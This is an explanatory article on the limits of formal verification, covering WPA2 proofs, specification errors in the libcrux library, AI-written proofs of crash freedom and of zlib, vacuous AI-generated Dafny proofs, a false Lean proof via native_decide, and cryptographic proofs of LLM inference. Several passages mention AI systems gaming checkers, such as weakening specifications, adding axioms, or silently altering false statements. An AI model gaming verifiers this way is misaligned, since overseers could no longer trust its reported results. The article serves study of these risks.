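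They compared verification to a team pressing air bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet without looking at it. Someone who pokes at random can tell the next person very little, but someone who smooths one corner completely can say that nobody needs to go back there. On this view, a proof should discourage further work inside the area it covers and direct attention to everything outside, which requires an exact description of that area. The Galois researchers blamed their own field for the temptation to write "we have proved this protocol secure" in abstracts and introductions, for fear that the actual theorem would not interest anyone.

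The advice is sound, but the comparison makes the boundary between what had been proved and what had not look easier to draw than it was. He and colleagues had proved only two properties of the handshake, under certain assumptions. The attack exploits the handshake itself, so a colleague who heard only that the handshake had been proved secure would have skipped the right place to look. The Stanford project page has a table of what the group proved about each protocol, and its entry for the Wi-Fi standard, "authentication, secrecy", is accurate, but only an expert would infer from it that nobody had checked the packet counter. Cremers and colleagues are more helpful to an outsider, because they list six modelling assumptions in one place and name the attack that they did not rule out.

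The Galois researchers also wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the models in the earlier proofs matched the standard. Three years later, Cremers and colleagues compared the two and found that the models lacked transitions that the standard contains.

It is hard to establish whether the 2005 proof made anyone complacent. For more than a decade, the only published attacks on the WPA2 handshake worked by guessing passwords, and Cremers and colleagues think the handshake received surprisingly little formal study for something so widely used. Green put much of the blame on the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the standard. The IEEE drafted its standards in private meetings and charged for copies. Researchers could get some of them free only after six months, by which time manufacturers had built them into their products. The Galois researchers also complained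 about the charges.

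## Wrong specifications inside a verified cryptographic library

The flaw in WPA2 was in the published standard. The standards behind libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, were sound, but its developers made mistakes when they rewrote them in a form that a proof checker can read. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a sister library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

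Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs, develops both libraries, and the messaging service Signal uses code from them. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software and published most of the findings on its blog.

The four specification and proof errors concern two algorithms meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two parties use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized them as FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. Cryspen's developers write the programs in Rust, and the tool hax translates them into F*, a language for proofs. The Z3 prover, which IronFleet also used, can then check the translated programs against a specification that the developers wrote by hand.

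### Three errors that no checker examined

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, the sender compresses each number to d bits. The recipient decompresses the result y by multiplying it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round a division by adding half the divisor first and then discarding the remainder. The divisor here is 2ᵈ, so the amount to add is 2ᵈ⁻¹. Compression divides by 3,329 instead, so there the right amount is 1,664. The libcrux specification used 1,664 for both:

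> FIPS 203: (3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down
>
> libcrux specification: (3329 × y + 1664) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

ML-KEM uses d = 1 for message bits. A 0 should decompress to 0 and a 1 to 1,665, but the wrong formula gives 832 and 2,496, the largest values that decryption reads as 0 and 1. Encryption deliberately adds small random errors, so a program that followed this specification would garble its own messages. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d in use. That is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

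The second error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that is quick to multiply, and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. Encryption does this twice, and the specification left out the second conversion back. It therefore added polynomials in two different forms, which gives a meaningless result. The specification of decryption, thirty lines further down, had the conversion in the right place, and so did the Rust program.

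The third was a lemma about unpacking 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. Such numbers run from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma's bound limited each to a single bit. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from the 1-bit version without changing the bound.

Z3 would probably have exposed all three errors if anyone had run it on them. The Rust program was correct in the first two cases, so trying to prove that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build settings made F* *admit* the relevant modules, which means accepting their claims without proof. The module with the 12-bit lemma was on a list of slow modules that the build skips by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that enabled them. The developer who added the false lemma had labelled the change "remove admit", and Cryspen's table of verification status listed the lemma's module as proved correct.

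### A multiplication that squares

The ML-DSA error is more instructive because running every proof would not have revealed it. Intel processors have instructions that multiply many pairs of numbers at once. F* cannot inspect a processor, so the developers described by hand what each instruction does. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that the developers defined x × y as x × x.

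The developers had also written roughly five lemmas on this operation, which describe ordinary multiplication. One equates multiplying by a power of two with shifting a number's bits to the left. Nobody had proved the lemmas, but F* treats a lemma as an axiom if the developers declare it in an interface file and supply no proof. An annotation also hid the operation's definition from Z3.

Suppose a proof has to show that the program gets 12 when it multiplies 3 by 4. The definition gives 9, but Z3 has no access to it. Z3 applies the lemma about powers of two, shifts the bits of 3 two places left, gets 12 and accepts the proof. Every step follows the rules. If Z3 also had access to the definition, it could derive 9 = 12. A prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including the correctness of a faulty program.

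Kobeissi calls the proofs that depend on these axioms unsound, which is logically correct because the axioms contradict one another. Symbolic Software's stronger claim, that the proofs would approve the code whether or not it was correct, seems too strong. As long as the definition stays hidden, Z3 uses only the lemmas, which match the processor's behavior. The risk is that a later proof will reveal the definition to Z3. The error did not affect the running program, which uses the processor's own multiplication.

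### Five ways to fail at the boundary

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen findings into five types, according to how each got past the boundary between verified and unverified code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, describes all five. Here each type stands beside a bug that fits it:

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries |
|---|---|
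| Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model in the proofs | On some ARM chips, a substitute for a missing instruction corrupted keys and signatures |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting only of zeros |
| The specification is consistent but lacks something that users need | Anyone could turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one, which Bitcoin's rules prohibit |
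| Code that joins verified parts together contains a slip | The ML-DSA verifier checked the previous row's count instead of the current one |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The four errors above |

Most of the nine bugs in unverified code resemble those at the edges of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. One of the nine repeats the WPA2 failure. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that hpke-rs kept its message counter in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages in one session the counter would return to zero under the same key without raising an error.

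The translation from Rust to F* is also part of the boundary. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five demonstration programs that each have a security gap but pass their tests, and hax translates all five without a warning.

### Cryspen's account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Like the Galois researchers, Bhargavan argued that proofs rule out whole classes of bugs and so let reviewers and testers concentrate on the unverified code. A library that uses verification will still have bugs, but in Bhargavan's experience over the past decade, they kept appearing in unverified components such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them.

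Bhargavan's main evidence was HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of verified source. Over nine years, most of the bugs that users found were in the unverified C code around it, which includes 1,800 lines of supporting code. The developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. This suggests that the HACL* code had followed the incorrect specifications. In libcrux, the ML-KEM code stayed correct only because nobody had made it match the incorrect specification.

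Bhargavan described libcrux as a young, pre-release library that was only partly verified, and advised people to talk to the developers before relying on it. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified code, one of them Bhargavan's own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by publishing the three ML-KEM errors, and added the multiplication error a week later.

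The two sides mean different things by "a bug in verified code". If it means a fault in a verified program that people run, none of the four errors is one, as Symbolic Software's own posts confirm. Independent tests also suggest that the ML-KEM program is correct. The blogger bshastry (2026), who compares cryptographic libraries, found that libcrux and two independent implementations produced identical bytes from the same inputs.

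Kobeissi's complaint about the documentation is harder to answer. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified before the developers merge any proposed change, which is inconsistent with a build that skips slow modules. The documentation of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) lists serialization and the high-level algorithms as formally verified, but those are the areas where the build admitted the proofs. Bhargavan said Cryspen had begun making its documentation more exact.

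### How serious the bugs were

Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells audits, and it later released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen had accused it of bad faith and blocked its GitHub account. Anyone can check whether a constant matches FIPS 203, but this background is a reason to treat the company's claims about severity with care.

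An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA the limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066. The encoding cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software called the check critical to security and described an attacker issuing certificates that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. The security advisory, which Endor Labs reproduces, states only that applications would have accepted signatures that a conforming implementation rejects. An honest signer never produces such a signature, and Symbolic Software did not demonstrate a forgery. Cryspen fixed the check in March.

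The counter bug in hpke-rs could expose messages, but only in a session with billions of them. Kobeissi reports that another bug, inconsistent byte order between two versions of the code, caused real decryption failures in Signal without any attacker. An attacker could not exploit the four specification errors, so "vulnerabilities" is a poor word for them.

### Amazon's verified library

Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same kinds of failure. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon managed them differently. It claims to have verified only parts of its libraries, reruns the proofs whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has proved for which processors.

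The developers of s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic routines, list "Wrong functional spec" first in their table of risks. They keep specifications short, such as "m × n modulo p", and test the code against official examples. They warn that their newer specifications, for hash functions, look more like programs and could more easily hide a mistake. The developers of mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code in Amazon's cryptographic library, label the gap between specification and desired behaviour "Is this what we wanted?"

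The mlkem-native developers are also frank about how much less they have tried to prove. Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 191 proofs about the C code for ML-KEM, which mainly rule out memory errors and arithmetic overflows. Another 36 show that assembly routines compute the right results. No machine-checked proof shows that the C code follows FIPS 203. mlkem-native has no formal specification of ML-KEM as a whole, so its developers could not have made the mistake of leaving a conversion out of a specification of encryption.

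Good documentation has not prevented failures either. The developers present the overflow proofs as protection against the subtlest bugs in ML-KEM arithmetic, but the abstract of *Understanding Formal Verification*, a 2026 ICMC conference talk, reports that the project's approach missed certain integer overflows.

### What the published standard contributed

IronFleet's developers could deny that their omission was a bug because no outside document stated what the library was for. Cryspen could not make that argument for its first two errors, because it set out to implement FIPS 203, which contains the decompression formula and the missing conversion. Part of Kobeissi's audit method is to compare constants, conversion steps and bounds with the published standard, using ordinary text tools. The other two are errors regardless of the standard, because the 12-bit lemma is arithmetically false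 and the multiplication contradicts its own lemmas.

The comparison still needs a careful human reader. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues observe in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that standards bodies typically write in semi-formal English, which is often unsuitable for verification, and they investigate formal specification languages as a remedy. If NIST had published a version that a proof checker could read, Cryspen would not have needed to transcribe the standard and could not have made errors doing so. But everyone would then inherit any mistake in NIST's text, as manufacturers did with WPA2, and would have no second version to compare it with.

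A standard may also omit requirements that some users want. The ECDSA standard allows both forms of a signature, while Bitcoin's rules allow only one. Whether libcrux was wrong to accept both therefore depends on which of the two its users follow.

If ML-KEM had been a company's private design and the F* file its only description, the formula with 1,664 would have been the definition of decompression. When the proof failed, the developers would have known that the program and the specification disagreed, but not which to change, and they might have changed the program to match the wrong specification. They could still have caught the mistake by trying to prove that decryption almost always recovers the original message, as it should in any encryption scheme. Either the wrong constant or the missing conversion would have made that proof fail.

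This substitute works because everyone agrees on what encryption is for, but it catches only some errors. The corresponding test for signatures is that the verifier accepts every honestly generated signature, and libcrux's verifier passed it even though its size check did nothing. To catch that error, the developers would have to state which signatures the verifier must *reject*, and without FIPS 204 they would have to work out the size limit themselves.

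Automated proofs still depend on the specifications. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CRYPTOPROVER, an AI system that verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. Mechanical checks reject any attempt to weaken the specification or invent axioms. The system can verify a library within hours, but only after it has been given the specifications. For ChaCha20, these could be taken from a published internet standard.

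## Software proofs written by AI

CRYPTOPROVER worked from specifications that people had already written. Most software has none, so before an AI can verify it, someone has to choose a property to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification start-up Theorem in which the properties came from existing tests. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, then wrote the proofs.

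### No crash on any input under 64 MB

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries using small test programs, each of which passes a string of bytes to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the following for 239 such programs from 123 libraries:

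> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

This theorem covers every possible input up to the limit, whereas fuzzing only samples them. It assumes that the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code in one file, and that Linux behaves as the researchers' model describes. The proofs were written in Rocq, and its proof checker, called the *kernel* (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), accepted them. They run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, while Keles writes of a billion.

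The stated limitations follow from these assumptions. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code from separate files at run time) and misbehaving hardware as risks that the proofs do not address. EconoTimes adds that the libraries may have other bugs. The test programs may not call every function in a library. The theorem is about RISC-V machine code, but most phones and laptops use ARM or Intel-type processors, which run different machine code. A memory error in a library's source code would usually affect the RISC-V version too, so the proof is good evidence about the other versions, but it does not rule out memory errors in them. Claude also patched some libraries before proving anything, and the theorem does not cover people who still run the unpatched code.

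Choosing this property avoids much of the trouble that Cryspen had. Almost nobody wants a library to crash, and people had written the tests for their own purposes before Claude saw them. The specification is therefore unlikely to require something wrong, but it omits almost everything a library is meant to do. An image decoder that ignored its input and returned a blank picture would satisfy it, unless a test program contained an assertion about the picture.

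OpenNET reports that, while attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

In two further experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the usual implementation, behaves. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases. A comparison like this can test a specification only when a trusted implementation already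 exists.

### A verified compressor and a 156-byte file

In another project, ten AI agents working on their own built lean-zip, a new implementation of zlib, and proved theorems about it. They used Lean, a language for both programs and proofs that, like Rocq, has a small kernel. The main theorem concerns what happens when someone compresses data and then decompresses it:

> For every string of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (about 1 GB), and every compression level, decompress(compress(d)) = d.

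On its own, this theorem is weaker than it looks. Two functions that copy their input would satisfy it, although they compress nothing and no other program could read their files as zlib data. Other proofs in the project cover parts of the compression format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any data.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation because the AI agent testing the code might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent, also Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with nearly 106 million executions. It found no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip, which is an excellent result for a compression library. But it found two defects elsewhere, either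 of which could be triggered by a malformed 156-byte ZIP archive.

A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. The part of lean-zip that reads archives tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number, so an archive that listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the archive's actual size. The agents had proved nothing about lean-zip's archive reader. The missing property is easy to write down. It could be, for example, that the reader never requests more memory than the archive's length.

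The second defect was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using 64-bit arithmetic that returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an archive's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and let the program read a practically unlimited number into them. Checking the stated size would have protected lean-zip from this defect as well, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed. The runtime is part of every compiled program's trusted computing base, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

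The author intended to test "purely the verified code" and counted the archive reader as part of it, but later found that no theorems covered the reader. As with WPA2, even a specialist could misjudge which code the proofs covered.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

People can read the main theorem of lean-zip and argue about it. They are less likely to do this when a language model writes thousands of programs to be verified. Researchers often report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that figure can leave out.

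They first reproduced a system that Li and colleagues had published in 2025. A language model, in this case Claude Opus 4.7, receives a programming problem and writes a solution in Dafny, the language IronFleet's developers used. Dafny's verifier checks the solution, and a tool translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard set, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples.

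Vempaty and colleagues then looked for *postconditions*, which state what must be true of a program's output. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had none. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. On two harder sets of problems, the corresponding figures were 2.7% and 2.3%.

The 1.9% figure counts only postconditions that refer to a named predicate, so it does not measure the share of proofs that are meaningful. It excludes an exact postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result equals 2x", but includes a reference to a predicate that is always true. The system also gives the model an example to imitate that has no postcondition, only a list of test cases with expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues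 consider the prompt a plausible cause of the low figure but did not isolate it from other causes, and they tested only one model. Dafny still proved other things about the samples, such as that they terminate, and most of the programs worked, since 92.6% of all samples passed HumanEval's tests.

The experiment does show that "99.1% verified" was no evidence that the programs solved the problems. For nearly all the samples, that evidence came from the tests.

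Their own system, VCG, is stricter. One AI agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and the system rejects any component whose postconditions do not mention the specification. For programs in Rust, they counted how many fully verified samples failed tests that the system had not seen:

| Problem set | Fully verified samples | Failed hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 | 11.5% |
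| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | 1,545 | 229 | 14.8% |

The failures are likely due to specifications that are too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the predicate "MaxCorrect" requires only that the output is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. But they did not diagnose the individual failures, some of which may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

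Another of their results concerns specifications more directly. Of the 1,316 VeriContest samples that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed the benchmark's complete set of checks, which includes whether the specification accepts the right inputs and outputs. Since all these samples had working programs and accepted proofs, faulty specifications probably account for most of the failures. As with IronFleet's omission, the danger lies in later changes to the programs.

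### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean's own checking came into question in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits found the flaw in Lean with the help of an OpenAI model.

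Lean can evaluate an expression by following the logical definitions step by step, with the kernel checking the result, or by compiling and running it, which is much faster. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a string. When the function was asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, its definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction, as with Cryspen's multiplication lemmas.

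The kernel made no mistake. A proof that relies on compiled code uses a Lean feature called native_decide, which adds an axiom stating that the compiled result is correct. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and for the false proof it listed this axiom alongside the three standard ones. Anyone who accepts such a proof adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement itself within five days.

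Trail of Bits recommends more work on alternative kernels. Several already exist, written by different people in different programming languages, and a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to pass another. Checking a proof with a second kernel is therefore good protection against an AI that searches for weaknesses in a particular checker. It would not by itself have exposed the false proof, because a second kernel also accepts axioms without proof. It would not have helped lean-zip either, because the problem there was in the code that runs, not in the checking.

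Keles describes a tool called comparator as the emerging standard for validating new Lean proofs. It checks that the proved theorem matches a separately supplied trusted statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. When Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by a team of Claude agents in just under two weeks, it reported that the proof used only the three standard axioms. A comparator had also matched the theorem's statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Most software has no equivalent of Mathlib, so the trusted statement has to come from another source.

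### The Riemann hypothesis and the Signal app

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true does not need to read those lines. They need to know that the checkers work and that the final theorem states this:

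> Every zero of the Riemann zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½.

The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is about as short as the informal one, although it depends on definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function. Mathematicians can test those definitions by using them to prove facts they already know. They have also agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means, so the formal statement does not have to capture a customer's wishes.

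Someone has to read the statement, even in mathematics. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Mathematicians also usually want to understand why a result is true. The kernel's approval does not explain why, and nobody could when the proof appeared.

A proof about software usually needs a long statement of what is being proved. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal, in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, which contain the specifications and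 a description of how the processor executes instructions.

That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, which leaves people much less to check. But at 50 lines to a page, the trusted part would still fill more than 500 pages, and Cryspen's multiplication error shows how much can depend on one line. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the proving agents could not weaken those specifications, as with CRYPTOPROVER. These safeguards do not protect against a mistake that the people who approved the specifications missed.

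### Testing a specification against what people want

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty lies in specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so the argument suits their business, but they cite independent measurements. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

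Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues introduced with the VeriContest benchmark, checks a specification directly by turning its postcondition into a small program and running it on outputs that people know to be right or wrong. A sound postcondition accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. This check would expose both the "MaxCorrect" predicate and the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies. Unlike mutating the program, it works before anyone has written the program. But someone has to know the right answers, and the check cannot reveal a requirement that none of the examples exercises or behaviour that never appears in the output, such as leaking the data.

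Benchmarks measure how well AI systems write specifications in general. FaithformBench, which Cornish and colleagues published in 2026, includes deliberately false statements, because a faithful translation of a false statement should also be false. One example is "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. An AI translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. This made the translated theorem true, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Tolmach and Klaus report that every specialised translator tested on the benchmark made silent corrections of this kind, and that those best at translating true statements did so most.

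Other benchmarks compare a formal description of a system with the system itself. Researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a distributed database, in a specification language. Claude returned essentially the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the protocol that etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

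A benchmark needs a reference answer for each item, so it covers only tasks that somebody has already specified correctly. A translator that scores well is more likely to get its next specification right, but the score doesn't show whether that specification is right. Having another language model judge the specification helps only partly. In a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs, such judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

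Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, and colleagues work on turning informal requests into formal statements, which they call *user-intent formalization*. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, for example, the correct output for 1, 2, 2, 3 could be 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. Their system TiCoder uses a language model to propose test cases that distinguish the possible readings. The user accepts or rejects each test case, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't match the user's answers. In a separate study, Lahiri and colleagues had language models write postconditions from ordinary code comments, and these caught 64 bugs from a collection of past faults in Java programs.

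Asking the user is the only one of these methods that consults the person whose intent matters, and answering questions is much easier than reading a page of logic. But the user can give a wrong answer, and sees only the cases that the language model asks about. If all the candidate programs handle an empty list the same way, nothing prompts the system to ask what should happen to one. The method also assumes that the person answering speaks for everyone affected. The comments in the second study have a related weakness, because a comment records what one programmer meant at the time of writing, and a postcondition derived from an outdated comment will enforce the wrong behaviour.

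## Cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output

Lahiri and colleagues try to find out what people want an ordinary program to do. Doing the same for a large language model would be far harder, because nobody has written down what it should answer to every prompt. But the model's provider can prove the narrower claim that a particular model produced a particular reply.

Customers have reason to want such a proof because they see only text when they use a model over the internet. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with a reply on its way to the user. A provider can also save money by rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers or dropping part of a long conversation. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers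 can't detect any of this from the text if it happens only occasionally. If providers published the weights, customers could rerun the model to check, but many providers treat the weights as trade secrets, and few customers have the hardware.

### The statement to prove

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves statements of this form:

> y = F(W, x, r)

- W is the model's weights, fixed by the published commitment c.
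- x is the prompt, divided into *tokens* (words or pieces of words).
- y is the reply, also a list of tokens.
- r is a random seed. Models often draw each token by a weighted lottery, and r fixes the draws. Sable computes r from a number chosen by the customer, together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the provider does not get to pick it.
- F is the whole procedure that turns the other three into a reply. It includes the arithmetic of every layer, the rule for drawing tokens and the rule for stopping.

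The stopping rule is easy to forget, but without it the first half of a valid reply would also count as valid, and a provider could cut answers short to save money. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system has this gap.

### From weights to equations

The provider first commits to the weights W. Sable encodes them with an error-correcting code that doubles their length. Changing a single weight then changes at least half of the encoded numbers in its block, so a few random checks will expose the change. Sable hashes the encoded numbers in groups, then repeatedly hashes the results until only a short value c remains. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute c.

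The next step is to replace the model's usual arithmetic. Computers normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In double precision, working out 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. The order on a graphics processor (GPU) can depend on how many requests it is handling, so the same weights and prompt can produce different replies. Sable defines F entirely in whole numbers and fixes every rounding so that there is a single correct y. Weights run from −127 to 127, and tables of precomputed values replace functions such as the exponential.

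The prover then writes each layer as equations. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying a matrix A of intermediate values by a matrix B of weights. Each entry of the product is a sum, Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ, which is already an equation. Rounding requires the prover to supply an extra number, the remainder. To show that 1,000 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover gives the remainder 0 and has to satisfy this condition:

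> 1,000 + 8 = 16 × 63 + 0, with a remainder between 0 and 15.

No other quotient and remainder satisfy the condition. Solberg proves that every such condition in Sable has exactly one solution. If a condition had more than one, a cheating provider could choose between several "correct" results.

The equations hold only modulo a prime number p, here 2,130,706,433, so an equation whose two sides differ by p would pass. A similar wraparound in Lean's runtime turned an enormous file size into 23 bytes. Solberg rules out wraparound in the equations by bounding every quantity. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of numbers up to 127 stays below 2²⁹, while p is almost 2³¹.

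### Sumcheck and lookups

A proof for 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model involves about 600 billion committed numbers, far too many for a customer to check one by one. *Sumcheck*, a protocol from 1992, lets a verifier check an enormous sum with very little work. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, but a toy example shows how it works. Let h(a, b) = a + 3b + 2ab, and suppose the prover claims that h sums to 10 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

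1. The prover adds up h over b only, leaving a open, and sends the result, 4a + 3. The verifier puts in a = 0 and a = 1, gets 3 + 7 = 10, and continues.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5. The prover now has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 4 × 5 + 3 = 23.
3. The prover sends h(5, b), which is 13b + 5. The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23 and picks a random value for b, say 2, which gives 31.
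4. The verifier calculates h(5, 2) directly and also gets 31.

A prover who claimed that the total was 11 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false claim passes that step only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. Sable's verifier picks from about 2¹²⁴ values. With m variables instead of two, the verifier goes through m short rounds instead of adding 2ᵐ terms.

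For a matrix product C = AB, the verifier combines all the entries of C with random coefficients. Sumcheck then reduces the claim about C to claims about two values, one calculated from A and the other from B. B consists of weights, so the prover settles the claim about B by opening the commitment to the weights. A came from earlier steps, so the prover works backwards through them in the same way until reaching the prompt.

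Sumcheck does not by itself show that a remainder lies between 0 and 15, or that a value came from the exponential table. For this the prover uses a *lookup argument*, which shows that every number in a long list a₁, …, a_N occurs in a public table. The verifier tests the following equation at a random point Z, where the right-hand sum runs over the table's entries v, and m_v is the number of times the list uses v:

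> 1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = Σ m_v/(Z − v)

If some a is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can match, unless a appears p times. In that case, its terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. The 16,384-token proof needs about 700 billion lookups, many more than p, so Sable splits them into batches smaller than p.

Finally, the prover replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything sent so far. This turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later without the provider's involvement. Solberg puts the chance that a cheating attempt succeeds at about 2⁻¹⁰³, under the usual idealised assumption about hash functions.

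### What the proofs cost

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, is the usual point of comparison. According to Song, it took 803 seconds to prove an inference of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Proofs of this period took far longer than running the model. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a 2025 system for the small model GPT-2, and found that a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the same machine took to generate the reply.

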